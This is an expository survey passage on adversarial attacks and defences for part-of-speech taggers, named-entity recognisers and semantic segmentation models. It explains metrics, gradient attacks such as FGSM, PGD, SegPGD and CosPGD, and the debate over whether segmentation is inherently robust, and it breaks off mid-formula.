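# Adversarial attacks on part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and semantic segmentation, and whether robustness transfers between images and text

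## Label sequences, pixel maps and what counts as an attack

In structured prediction, a machine-learning model predicts many linked labels from one input. A part-of-speech tagger gives each word of a sentence its grammatical class, such as noun or verb. A named-entity recogniser marks the words that make up the names of people, places and organisations. Both models do sequence labelling, in which every word receives a label. A semantic segmentation model gives each pixel of an image a class, such as road or pedestrian. Taggers and entity recognisers mostly supply input to other language software, while segmentation models help driverless cars and surgical robots interpret camera images.

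An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong output. Early work concerned image classifiers, which give one label per picture, and much of the theory still assumes a single label. Models that output a tag sequence or a pixel map raise two further questions. The first is whether the form of the output changes how an attack works and what a defence has to do. The second is whether results carry over between images and text, which could mean that a defence invented for pixels also works on words, or that a model hardened against altered images becomes harder to fool with altered text. Mostly separate groups have studied images and text, using different measures, so comparing their results requires care.

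### Tags for words

Given the sentence "Angela Merkel visited Bari", a part-of-speech tagger should return proper noun, proper noun, verb, proper noun. The number of possible tags depends on the dataset. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev, 2017) used 45 for English newspaper text and 17 for a collection of 27 languages.

Named-entity recognition is about spans, since "Angela Merkel" is one name made of two words. Ramshaw and Marcus (1995), in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, turned a similar problem, finding noun phrases, into word labelling. They marked words inside a phrase I and words outside O, and kept B for the first word of a phrase that directly follows another. A later convention puts B at the start of every span. Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra, in *Representing Text Chunks*, compared seven such schemes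 and found no significant difference in how well their system performed. Entity recognisers add the type of name to the tag, so that B-PER begins a person and I-LOC continues a location. With B at every start, the example looks like this:

| Word | True tag | A faulty prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Angela | B-PER | B-PER |
| Merkel | I-PER | O |
| visited | O | O |
| Bari | B-LOC | B-LOC |

Four entity types make nine tags, and four words then allow 9⁴ = 6,561 tag sequences. Many of them are nonsense: I-PER cannot follow B-LOC, for instance. A model that decides each word's tag independently has no way to represent such a rule. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, therefore put a conditional random field (CRF) on top of their network. A CRF scores a whole tag sequence $\mathbf{y}$ for a sentence $\mathbf{X}$ of $n$ words:

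$$s(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{y})=A_{y_0,y_1}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(P_{i,y_i}+A_{y_i,y_{i+1}}\big)$$

$P_{i,y_i}$ is the network's score for tag $y_i$ on word $i$. $A$ is a learned table with a score for each pair of neighbouring tags, including artificial tags for the start and end of the sentence. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{X})=\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{y})}}{\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}}e^{s(\mathbf{X},\tilde{\mathbf{y}})}}$$

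The sum runs over every possible sequence, and training raises the log-probability of the correct one. Because $A$ links only neighbouring tags, the model can find the best sequence without listing all 6,561. It moves along the sentence and, at each word, keeps only the best path ending in each tag.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "Merkel" 2.2 for O and 2.0 for I-PER. A word-by-word tagger picks O and leaves the word out of the name. Now let the table give 1.0 to the step from B-PER to I-PER and 0.5 to the other steps around that word. The path through I-PER scores 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the path through O scores 0.5 + 2.2 + 0.5 = 3.2, so the CRF keeps "Merkel" in the name. The table's scores are only learned preferences. The sum in the denominator still includes invalid sequences, so a large enough change in the word scores can make the model output one.

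### Classes for pixels

A segmentation model returns one score map per class. For an image of $w \times h$ pixels with $K$ possible classes, this gives $w \times h \times K$ scores, which *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) writes as $u_{ijk}$. The predicted class of pixel $(i,j)$ is the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_k u_{ijk}$.

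Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to get such maps from an ordinary image classifier. They converted its final layers into convolutions, which produce a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single answer, and then enlarged the grid to the size of the image. Their training loss sums one loss per pixel. They also dropped the random fields that some earlier systems had used to tidy up the output, so their model has no counterpart to the table $A$, which builds links between labels into a CRF tagger's scoring rule. Neighbouring pixels still tend to get the same label because their scores come from nearly the same input. In the version built on the VGG classifier, each output unit depends on a window 404 pixels wide.

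The scale differs as well. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with 5,000 finely labelled images that average almost 1.9 million labelled pixels each. Its benchmark uses 19 classes.

### Two worked examples

In the faulty prediction above, three of four tags are right, so token accuracy is 75%. Researchers usually score entity recognition by whole names instead. Under the rule that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, set for a widely used benchmark, a predicted entity counts only if it matches the true one exactly. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, recall is the share of true entities that the system found, and entity F1 is their harmonic mean:

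$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The model predicted two entities, "Angela" and "Bari", and only "Bari" is right. The sentence also contains two entities, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

An attack that lowers token accuracy further can do less damage to F1. If the model had also missed "Angela", token accuracy would fall to 50%, but F1 would rise to 67%, because the model would no longer be predicting a false entity.

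If a model labels every pixel as road in an image with eight road pixels and two pedestrian pixels, its pixel accuracy is 80%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class by the number of pixels that belong to the class or received its label. Here the IoU is 8/10 for road and 0/2 for pedestrian, so the mean over the two classes (mIoU) is 40%. If the model instead finds both pedestrian pixels and mislabels two road pixels as pedestrian, pixel accuracy is still 80%, but the IoU is 6/8 for road and 2/4 for pedestrian, so mIoU is 62.5%. Ulku and Akagündüz (2019), in *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images*, prefer IoU to pixel accuracy because it takes false alarms into account.

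Pixel accuracy and mIoU differ widely on real data too. On part of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, the best model of Long and colleagues reached 90.3% pixel accuracy and 62.7% mIoU. About three quarters of the labelled pixels there are background, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would score roughly 75% on pixel accuracy and, with 21 classes, under 4% on mIoU.

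mIoU has blind spots of its own. Cordts and colleagues point out that it favours objects that fill a large area of the image, and a distant pedestrian does not. Nor is it sensitive to fine boundaries: when Long and colleagues shrank the true label maps by a factor of eight and enlarged them again, the result still scored 96.4%. The treatment of background matters as well. Many evaluations leave background pixels out, but Croce and colleagues argue that an attacker would hardly spare them, and train their models with background as a class like any other.

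For text, researchers must also choose whether to count wrong words or sentences with any wrong word. If a tagger is right on 97.5% of words and its errors fall independently, it gets a 20-word sentence entirely right only about 60% of the time. A sentence-level attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sentence error rate before the attack. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, report both word and sentence error rates for a parser, a model that predicts which word each word depends on. With the agreement of two other parsers taken as the truth, their target parser erred on 4.6% of words and 40.7% of sentences before any attack.

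### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, separate white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters or other internals, from black-box attacks, which use only its answers. They also distinguish attacks that succeed with any wrong answer from targeted ones, which must produce a particular answer. When a model labels every pixel, the target can be a whole map. Croce and colleagues illustrate one attack that aims to get an entire scene labelled as grass or sky.

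The most common threat model for images requires the perturbation $\delta$ to satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified such a bound by the precision of the data, arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the file to record. Budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 are well above that level, but they still leave the true label of each pixel unchanged. A patch attack lets the attacker change pixel values by any amount, but only inside a limited region, such as a sticker on a wall.

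Text has no equally natural bound. Attackers may edit characters ("Bari" to "Bari1"), swap words for synonyms or for words with similar embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent them), or replace whole entities. Edits are easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to what a reader would notice. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of inserting "not", a one-word edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

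An attack on a tagger arguably needs to preserve the correct tags rather than the meaning of the sentence. Replacing "Bari" with "Turin" changes the facts but none of the correct tags, so it is a fair attack on an entity recogniser. Freer edits can change the correct tags along with the sentence.

### Gradient steps on pixels

A model's loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ with true labels $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step:

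$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. The method then moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why these tiny changes add up. If a model's response is roughly linear in $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the response by $\epsilon mn$. A colour image of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 values, so with weights of average size 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, the response shifts by nearly 12, although no pixel has visibly changed.

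FGSM is a rough tool, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design goal was speed, not the closest possible adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

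$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed point. For a pixel bound, this means clipping. With a budget of 4 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 120 can go to 122 and then 124, but a third step to 126 is clipped back to 124. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the value reverses direction, which cannot happen in FGSM.

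Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their result is decent evidence for this conjecture on small image classifiers, where the attacker has only one label to flip. Against a segmentation model, the attacker maximises a sum of losses over all pixels, and a single perturbation has to flip 100,000 predictions or more, so the conjecture does not automatically apply.

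### Why words resist the same step

An attacker can compute a gradient for text. For example, a CRF tagger's loss, $-\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{X})$, varies smoothly with the word embeddings. But moving a word's vector slightly along the gradient almost never produces the vector of another word, whereas changing a pixel value from 120 to 121 still produces an image. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists this as one of two basic obstacles with text, along with the lack of an obvious distance between sentences.

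The usual fix is to choose the real word whose embedding is nearest to the moved vector. If the step is small, this may well be the original word. If the step is large, the gradient is a poor guide to the new word's effect, because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the starting point. Han and colleagues give an example in which such a step changes "I am a writer" to "I fires a writer", which is ungrammatical and has a different structure from the original.

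Guo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by optimising a table of probabilities for every vocabulary word at each position, rather than a single sentence. They feed the model a mixture of word embeddings weighted by these probabilities. The table is continuous, so they can optimise it with gradients. Extra terms in the loss penalise text that is not fluent or that drifts from the original meaning. The mixtures are not text, so the attacker then draws sentences from the table. Some of these fail, and the attacker keeps one that fools the model.

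### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the data come from. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current model, updates the parameters on the altered inputs with their original labels, and repeats. Ten attack steps mean ten extra gradient computations per update, so the method is expensive.

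Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a version that needs less computation, with FGSM as the attack and equal weight on clean and altered inputs. On handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such error rates depend on the attack. PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not provably the worst one. Ruling out a worse one takes a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

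The set $\mathcal{S}$ in the formula is awkward to choose for text. Yasunaga and colleagues perturb the embeddings of words and characters, which keeps the gradient step intact and makes training straightforward. But an attacker who can only type cannot produce those perturbed vectors, so resistance to them falls under a different threat model. Only a test with real edits can show whether it also helps against misspellings or swapped names.

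## Whether many outputs make a model harder to fool

An attacker who alters an image must find one perturbation that works on every pixel the model labels. A change that makes the model label a road pixel as pavement may do nothing to a pixel on a cyclist, or may even raise the model's confidence in its label there. This made it plausible that a model with two million outputs is harder to fool than a model with one, and for several years that was a common belief about segmentation models. One group derived a formula that seemed to explain it, but the formula, though correct, supports a much narrower claim.

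### The first attacks on whole label maps

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked all the pixels of an object together. Let $u_{n,c}(x)$ be the model's score for class $c$ at pixel $n$, let $l_n$ be the pixel's correct class, and let $l'_n$ be a wrong class that the attacker picks. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

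$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[u_{n,l_n}(x+\delta)-u_{n,l'_n}(x+\delta)\big]$$

The attacker assigns wrong classes by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so the target for all dog pixels might be "train". At each step, DAG leaves out the pixels that are already misclassified and adds up the gradients of the rest. It scales the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 out of 255, then adds it to the image. It stops when every target pixel is misclassified, or after 200 steps.

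On PASCAL VOC photographs, DAG cut the mIoU of a fully convolutional network built on VGG from 65.5% to 4.1%. The attack did not target background pixels. With 21 classes, a perfect score on background alone would give an mIoU of 4.8%, so the network can have segmented hardly any objects correctly. The root-mean-square size of the perturbation was below 1/255. When Xie and colleagues shuffled its rows and columns, the mIoU returned to 65.5%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size.

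They also attacked object detectors, which classify candidate boxes instead of pixels. They judged detectors harder to fool, arguably because an image has far more possible boxes than pixels. This is an early version of the many-outputs argument, but their step counts only partly support it. Fooling a detector built on ZFNet, a small network, took 47 steps on average, against 32 for a segmentation model built on the similarly small AlexNet. When both models were built on VGG, the detector took 41 steps and the segmentation model 54.

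DAG works on class scores, whereas researchers judge segmentation by mIoU. An attacker can't follow the gradient of mIoU, because it stays constant until some pixel changes class and then jumps. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, built a differentiable stand-in for such scores. Let $s(x,y)$ be the model's score for a complete output $y$, $\hat y$ the output it predicts, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ the task's own loss, such as one minus the IoU. The stand-in is

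$$\bar\ell_H(x,y)=\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[s(x,y)-s(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y)$$

The first factor is a probability under the normal curve. It is 0.5 when the correct and predicted outputs tie, and 0.98 when the predicted one leads by 2. Since it never exceeds 1, the stand-in never exceeds the true loss, and it approaches the true loss as the wrong output pulls ahead. Its gradient lowers $s(x,y)$ and raises $s(x,\hat y)$, both with weight

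$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(s(x,y)-s(x,\hat y))^2/2}\;\ell(\hat y,y)$$

The task loss is only a multiplier here, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate it. The exponential makes the weight largest at a tie. If the model's prediction is already correct, the loss is zero, so the attacker substitutes another output, such as the runner-up.

On Cityscapes, the Houdini attack halved a segmentation model's mIoU with a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.0026, about 30% smaller than the 0.0037 that an attack on the ordinary training loss needed. But when Cisse and colleagues ran both attacks to convergence to make the model output a chosen label map, the perturbations were about equally visible. On a speech recogniser, which outputs a sequence of characters, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack on the training loss at the smallest distortion they tried. Making the recogniser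 output a chosen sentence was much harder, and the attack came close only when that sentence sounded like the original.

### How segmentation got a reputation for robustness

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compares eight segmentation architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. The attacks are FGSM and iterated versions of it, with perturbation budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255. Because the networks differ in accuracy before any attack, the paper reports the IoU ratio, which is a network's IoU on attacked images divided by its IoU on clean ones.

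No network resisted the attacks well. Every network lost at least 9% of its IoU even when the attack changed pixel values by at most 0.25/255, a change that usually disappears when the values are rounded to whole numbers. Networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, were generally more robust than plain chains of layers such as VGG. Larger networks were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of parameters, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 megabytes. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images, but Deeplab v2 kept a higher IoU under attack.

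Deeplab v2 processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. Under FGSM at 8/255, it retained 53.1% of its IoU, compared with 37.7% for a version that used only the full-size image. Perturbations seem to depend on the scale at which the attacker makes them, since iterated ones made at half size did no measurable damage at full size. But an attacker can compute gradients through all three sizes at once. Under an iterated attack that did this, the multiscale network retained only 21.5% of its IoU, compared with 15.5% for the full-size version under an attack computed on that version.

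The same thing happened with JPEG compression. When Arnab and colleagues recompressed attacked images before feeding them to Deeplab v2, its IoU rose from 15.5% to 47.7%. The IoU fell to 19.7% when they averaged the attack's gradients over random recompressions.

Their experiment with conditional random fields (CRFs) bears most directly on linked outputs. The CRF they tested favours giving the same label to pixels that are close together or similar in colour. A network with a CRF layer withstood untargeted attacks better than the same network without one. More smoothing didn't bring more robustness, though one might expect it to make a single pixel's label harder to change. The CRF helped because it made the network very confident (99.1% on average, up from 95.2%), which shrinks the loss and leaves an attacker with little gradient to follow. Perturbations computed on the network without its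 CRF worked better against the full model than perturbations computed on the full model. The CRF made almost no difference against targeted attacks, which still had a strong gradient.

Arnab and colleagues recommended networks like Deeplab v2 for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness", but their experiments compared segmentation networks only with each other, not with image classifiers. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) drew a broader conclusion in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, citing this work and Houdini as showing that segmentation is inherently robust compared with classification. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which Torr also co-wrote, describes a narrower belief, that segmentation models resist perturbations made on a different model. There was some evidence for this in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, where perturbations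 made on the VGG-based network lowered the mIoU of a ResNet-based one only from 76.1% to 74.0%.

### Why gradients cancel

Mao and colleagues offered an explanation that treats a segmentation model as doing one task per pixel and measures its vulnerability by how far a small perturbation can raise the average loss. For a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$, that rise is approximately $\epsilon$ times the length of the average loss's gradient, so their explanation depends on how long that gradient is.

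Take $M$ outputs whose loss gradients $\mathbf g_1,\dots,\mathbf g_M$ all have length $\sigma$, and let every pair have correlation $r$, so that $\mathbf g_i\cdot\mathbf g_j=r\sigma^2$. Then

$$\Big\|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf g_i\Big\|^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_{i}\|\mathbf g_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf g_i\cdot\mathbf g_j\Big)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2}{M^2}$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and taking the square root gives the length of the average gradient relative to a single one:

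$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,r}{M}}$$

The general theorem allows each pair its own covariance and reduces to this expression when all pairs are alike. With unrelated outputs ($r=0$), the relative length is $1/\sqrt M$, or 0.10 for 100 outputs. At $r=0.25$, the same 100 outputs give 0.51. Adding more then has almost no effect, because the expression can't fall below $\sqrt r$, and even two million pixels give 0.50. If the outputs are perfectly correlated, nothing cancels and the relative length stays at 1.

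Mao and colleagues checked the prediction on a trained Cityscapes model by attacking random subsets of its pixels. As the subsets grew, the joint gradient shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks rose. Most of the gain came from the first few pixels. They explain that a few random pixels tend to be far apart and largely unrelated, while larger subsets contain more neighbours with correlated gradients.

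### What the average leaves out

The experiment used the same model throughout and changed only how many pixels the attacker tried to make it misclassify, from a few to many. The gradient $\mathbf g_1$ of the first pixel's loss has the same length whether the model has one output or two million, so an attacker who cares only about that pixel can follow this gradient and ignore the other outputs. Mao and colleagues accept this and note that attacking a single task damages that task more than attacking all of them together.

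Many attackers need only one error. To make a driverless car miss a pedestrian, they can flip one patch of neighbouring pixels, whose gradients probably point in similar directions and so mostly don't cancel out. Under the exact-match rule for entities, changing the tag of "Merkel" from I-PER to O is enough to make "Angela Merkel" count as missed. Extra outputs help an attacker who will accept any error. If each of 100 outputs independently had a 1% chance of being easy to flip, 63% of inputs would have at least one easily flipped output.

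The argument is also weaker than it looks against an attacker who wants to change every output. Suppose there are 100 unrelated outputs and the attacker takes a small step along the average gradient. Each loss rises by a tenth as much as it would if the step targeted that output alone, but the total rise across all 100 is ten times that of the single-output attack. A tenth of the effect can still be enough to change a pixel's label if attacking that pixel alone would take only a small fraction of the perturbation budget.

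Finally, the formula describes one very small step. An iterated attack recomputes the gradient after each step and can target the pixels that are still classified correctly, as DAG does. Word swaps are never small steps, so the formula fits them poorly. Sharing one input across all outputs can still help a defender prove guarantees, because the perturbations that flip different outputs may be incompatible.

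Mao and colleagues make a second claim that cancellation doesn't explain. They found that training a model on an additional task, such as estimating depth, makes its main task more robust even when the attacker targets only the main task. If so, the extra training must have changed the main task's own gradient. Across 110 pairs of tasks on indoor scenes, the second task helped under attack in 90, and the average improvement was about 10% in relative terms. For segmentation on Cityscapes, with a budget of 4/255, they measured these mIoU scores:

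| Attack | Trained on segmentation only | Trained with a second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 49.6% |
| FGSM | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Adding the second task raises the score by only a point or two, while the choice of attack changes it by more than twenty, and neither model is useful under the strongest attack. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues later found in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that adding tasks blindly gives "a false sense of robustness", and that any benefit depends on which tasks are added.

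### What stronger attacks found

The table also suggests a problem with the earlier evidence, because a short attack that leaves many pixels correct may have stopped too early. Arnab and colleagues set the number of attack steps by a rule from image classification, which gives 5 steps at a budget of 4/255 and 10 at 8/255. DAG had needed 54 steps on average for the VGG-based network.

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, searched for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify at least 99% of the labelled pixels, rather than fixing a perturbation budget and measuring the damage. The search has one constraint per pixel, or about two million for a full Cityscapes image. On Cityscapes, the average perturbation was below 1/255 for every model they tested, including one trained to resist attacks. In one example, changing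 no pixel value by more than 0.53/255 was enough.

Changes that small may not survive saving the image with whole-number pixel values, so they measure the model's sensitivity more than what an attacker could deliver in a file. Still, the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are several times larger. Cancellation may well make it harder to flip all the pixels than to flip one, but these models' margins were far too small for that to protect them. Rony and colleagues conclude that Arnab and colleagues largely overestimated robustness, because FGSM and its variants measure it only roughly.

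Attacks with a fixed budget led to the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues found that even adversarially trained segmentation models could lose nearly all their mIoU when an attack ran for enough steps and put more weight on pixels that were still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues got even stronger results by combining several attacks. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the inherent robustness of segmentation a "mistaken belief" created by early attacks, and write that segmentation models are as vulnerable as classifiers when the attack is strong enough. The comparison is loose because fooling a classifier means changing one label, while fooling a segmentation model usually means changing the labels of nearly all pixels.

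## How attacks on semantic segmentation choose which pixels to push

PGD attacks a segmentation model by changing the image to raise a single quantity. Using the sum of the losses at all pixels wastes much of the attack, because a pixel's loss keeps growing after the model has misclassified it. PGD can therefore keep raising the sum by making wrong pixels more wrong while the correct ones stay correct. The early belief that segmentation is robust rested partly on such attacks. Since 2022, several groups have changed the loss to give more weight to pixels the model still classifies correctly.

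Below, we call a pixel right if the model labels it correctly and wrong if not. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks are white-box and untargeted, and they can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$.

### Where the gradient goes

The usual loss at a pixel is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class $y$. The model computes its probabilities $p_k$ from the class scores $u_k$ with a softmax. For the whole image, the chain rule gives

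$$\nabla_x\sum_a L(u_a,y_a)=\sum_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}$$

where $a$ runs over the pixels and $k$ over the $K$ classes. The last factor describes how the scores respond to a change in the image. The factor before it acts as the pixel's weight in the sum, and for cross-entropy it equals $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_y-1$ for the true one. Croce and colleagues bound the length of this vector of weights:

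$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\;\le\;\|\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}\|_2^2\;\le\;(1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y)$$

The squared length is $(1-p_y)^2$ for the true class plus the sum of $p_k^2$ over the others. The other probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows from $p_k^2\le p_k$, but $2(1-p_y)^2$ is a tighter one, because the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. The length therefore lies between $1-p_y$ and about 1.41 times that, so $1-p_y$ is a fair measure of how much a pixel counts.

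If a misclassified pixel has $p_y=0.02$ and a correctly classified one has $p_y=0.9$, cross-entropy gives them weights of about 0.98 and 0.10, so the pixel the attacker has already flipped counts almost ten times as much as the one still to flip. If a tenth of an image's pixels are misclassified with these values and the rest are correct, the misclassified tenth holds just over half of the total weight. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so where the two groups' gradients for a colour value have opposite signs, the group with more total weight determines whether that value goes up or down.

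Training needs this behaviour, because a model should learn most from its mistakes. It also does little harm in an attack on an image classifier, which succeeds as soon as the one label is wrong. It becomes a problem when an attack has flipped some labels but not others.

Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, tracked the losses of correctly and incorrectly classified pixels separately, and found that the incorrectly classified ones made up most of the total loss. PGD on plain cross-entropy still makes progress, but slowly. At a budget of 8/255, the mIoU of an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes fell from 28.8% after 10 steps to 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. Stopping at 10 steps would therefore have given a score about seven times the 100-step score.

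### Weights based on right and wrong

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, splits the $N$ pixels into the right ones, $P^T$, and the wrong ones, $P^F$, and weights the two groups differently:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{j\in P^T}L_j+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k\in P^F}L_k,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

$t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is 0, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. By the last step $\lambda$ has risen to just under ½, and the loss is nearly plain cross-entropy.

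Xie and colleagues' Dense Adversary Generation ignores pixels once the model misclassifies them, which amounts to keeping $\lambda$ at 0. After later steps, the model may classify some of those pixels correctly again. Gu and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ during the attack worked better than holding it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Two curved schedules did about as well as the linear one.

SegPGD's schedule soon shifts weight back to the misclassified pixels. Of the two example pixels, the correctly classified one counts for more only while $(1-\lambda)\times0.10$ exceeds $\lambda\times0.98$, or while $\lambda$ is below about 0.093. This covers the first 19 steps of a 100-step attack. For the remaining steps, a confidently misclassified pixel again outweighs a confidently correct one.

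Croce and colleagues went back to ignoring wrong pixels altogether. Their masked cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{MCE}}=\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k=y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y)$$

where the first factor is 1 for a right pixel and 0 for a wrong one. They acknowledge that pixels may flip back and forth, yet in their tests this loss gave the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of 18 cases. It did best at large budgets. They conjecture that a large budget drives wrong pixels far past the point where the label changes, so that few of them return when the attack stops watching them. With a small budget, many pixels sit close to that point on one side or the other, and the attack has to keep an eye on all of them.

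### Weights based on confidence

A mask treats a pixel that is barely right and one that is barely wrong as opposites, although a tiny change could swap them. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, argue that such jumps make the gradient's direction fluctuate from step to step and slow the attack down. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and the true label, written as a vector $\mathbf{e}_y$ with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

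$$\cos(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{e}_y)=\frac{p_y}{\|\mathbf{p}\|_2}$$

The cosine weight is close to 1 for pixels the model confidently classifies correctly and close to 0 for those it confidently misclassifies, and it varies smoothly in between. For a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the cosine to the target, so pixels that already match the target count least.

On DeepLabV3, another common network, the gradient changed direction less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD. After 100 steps on PASCAL VOC, the mIoU was 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost 0% under CosPGD. The attacks differed more in speed. With a budget of 8/255 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, CosPGD reduced the mIoU of the SegFormer network to 0.00% in 10 steps, while under SegPGD it was still 0.05% after 100 steps.

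A gap of 0.05 points has no practical importance once a model has failed, but a slow attack can also rank models wrongly when it runs for only a few steps. After three steps of SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3. From five steps on, DeepLabV3 looked more robust, as it had under CosPGD from the beginning. Agnihotri and colleagues also show an image in which PGD and SegPGD made the model label most of the picture as a class that was already present in it. The region that really belonged to that class kept its correct label under both attacks, and only CosPGD changed it to a third class.

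Croce and colleagues got a similar effect by replacing cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When one of the distributions is a definite label, it depends only on $p_y$:

$$L_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{2}{1+p_y}+p_y\log\frac{2p_y}{1+p_y}+(1-p_y)\log 2\Big]$$

It rises from 0 when $p_y=1$ to $\log 2$, about 0.69, when $p_y=0$, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

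$$\tfrac12\,p_y\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

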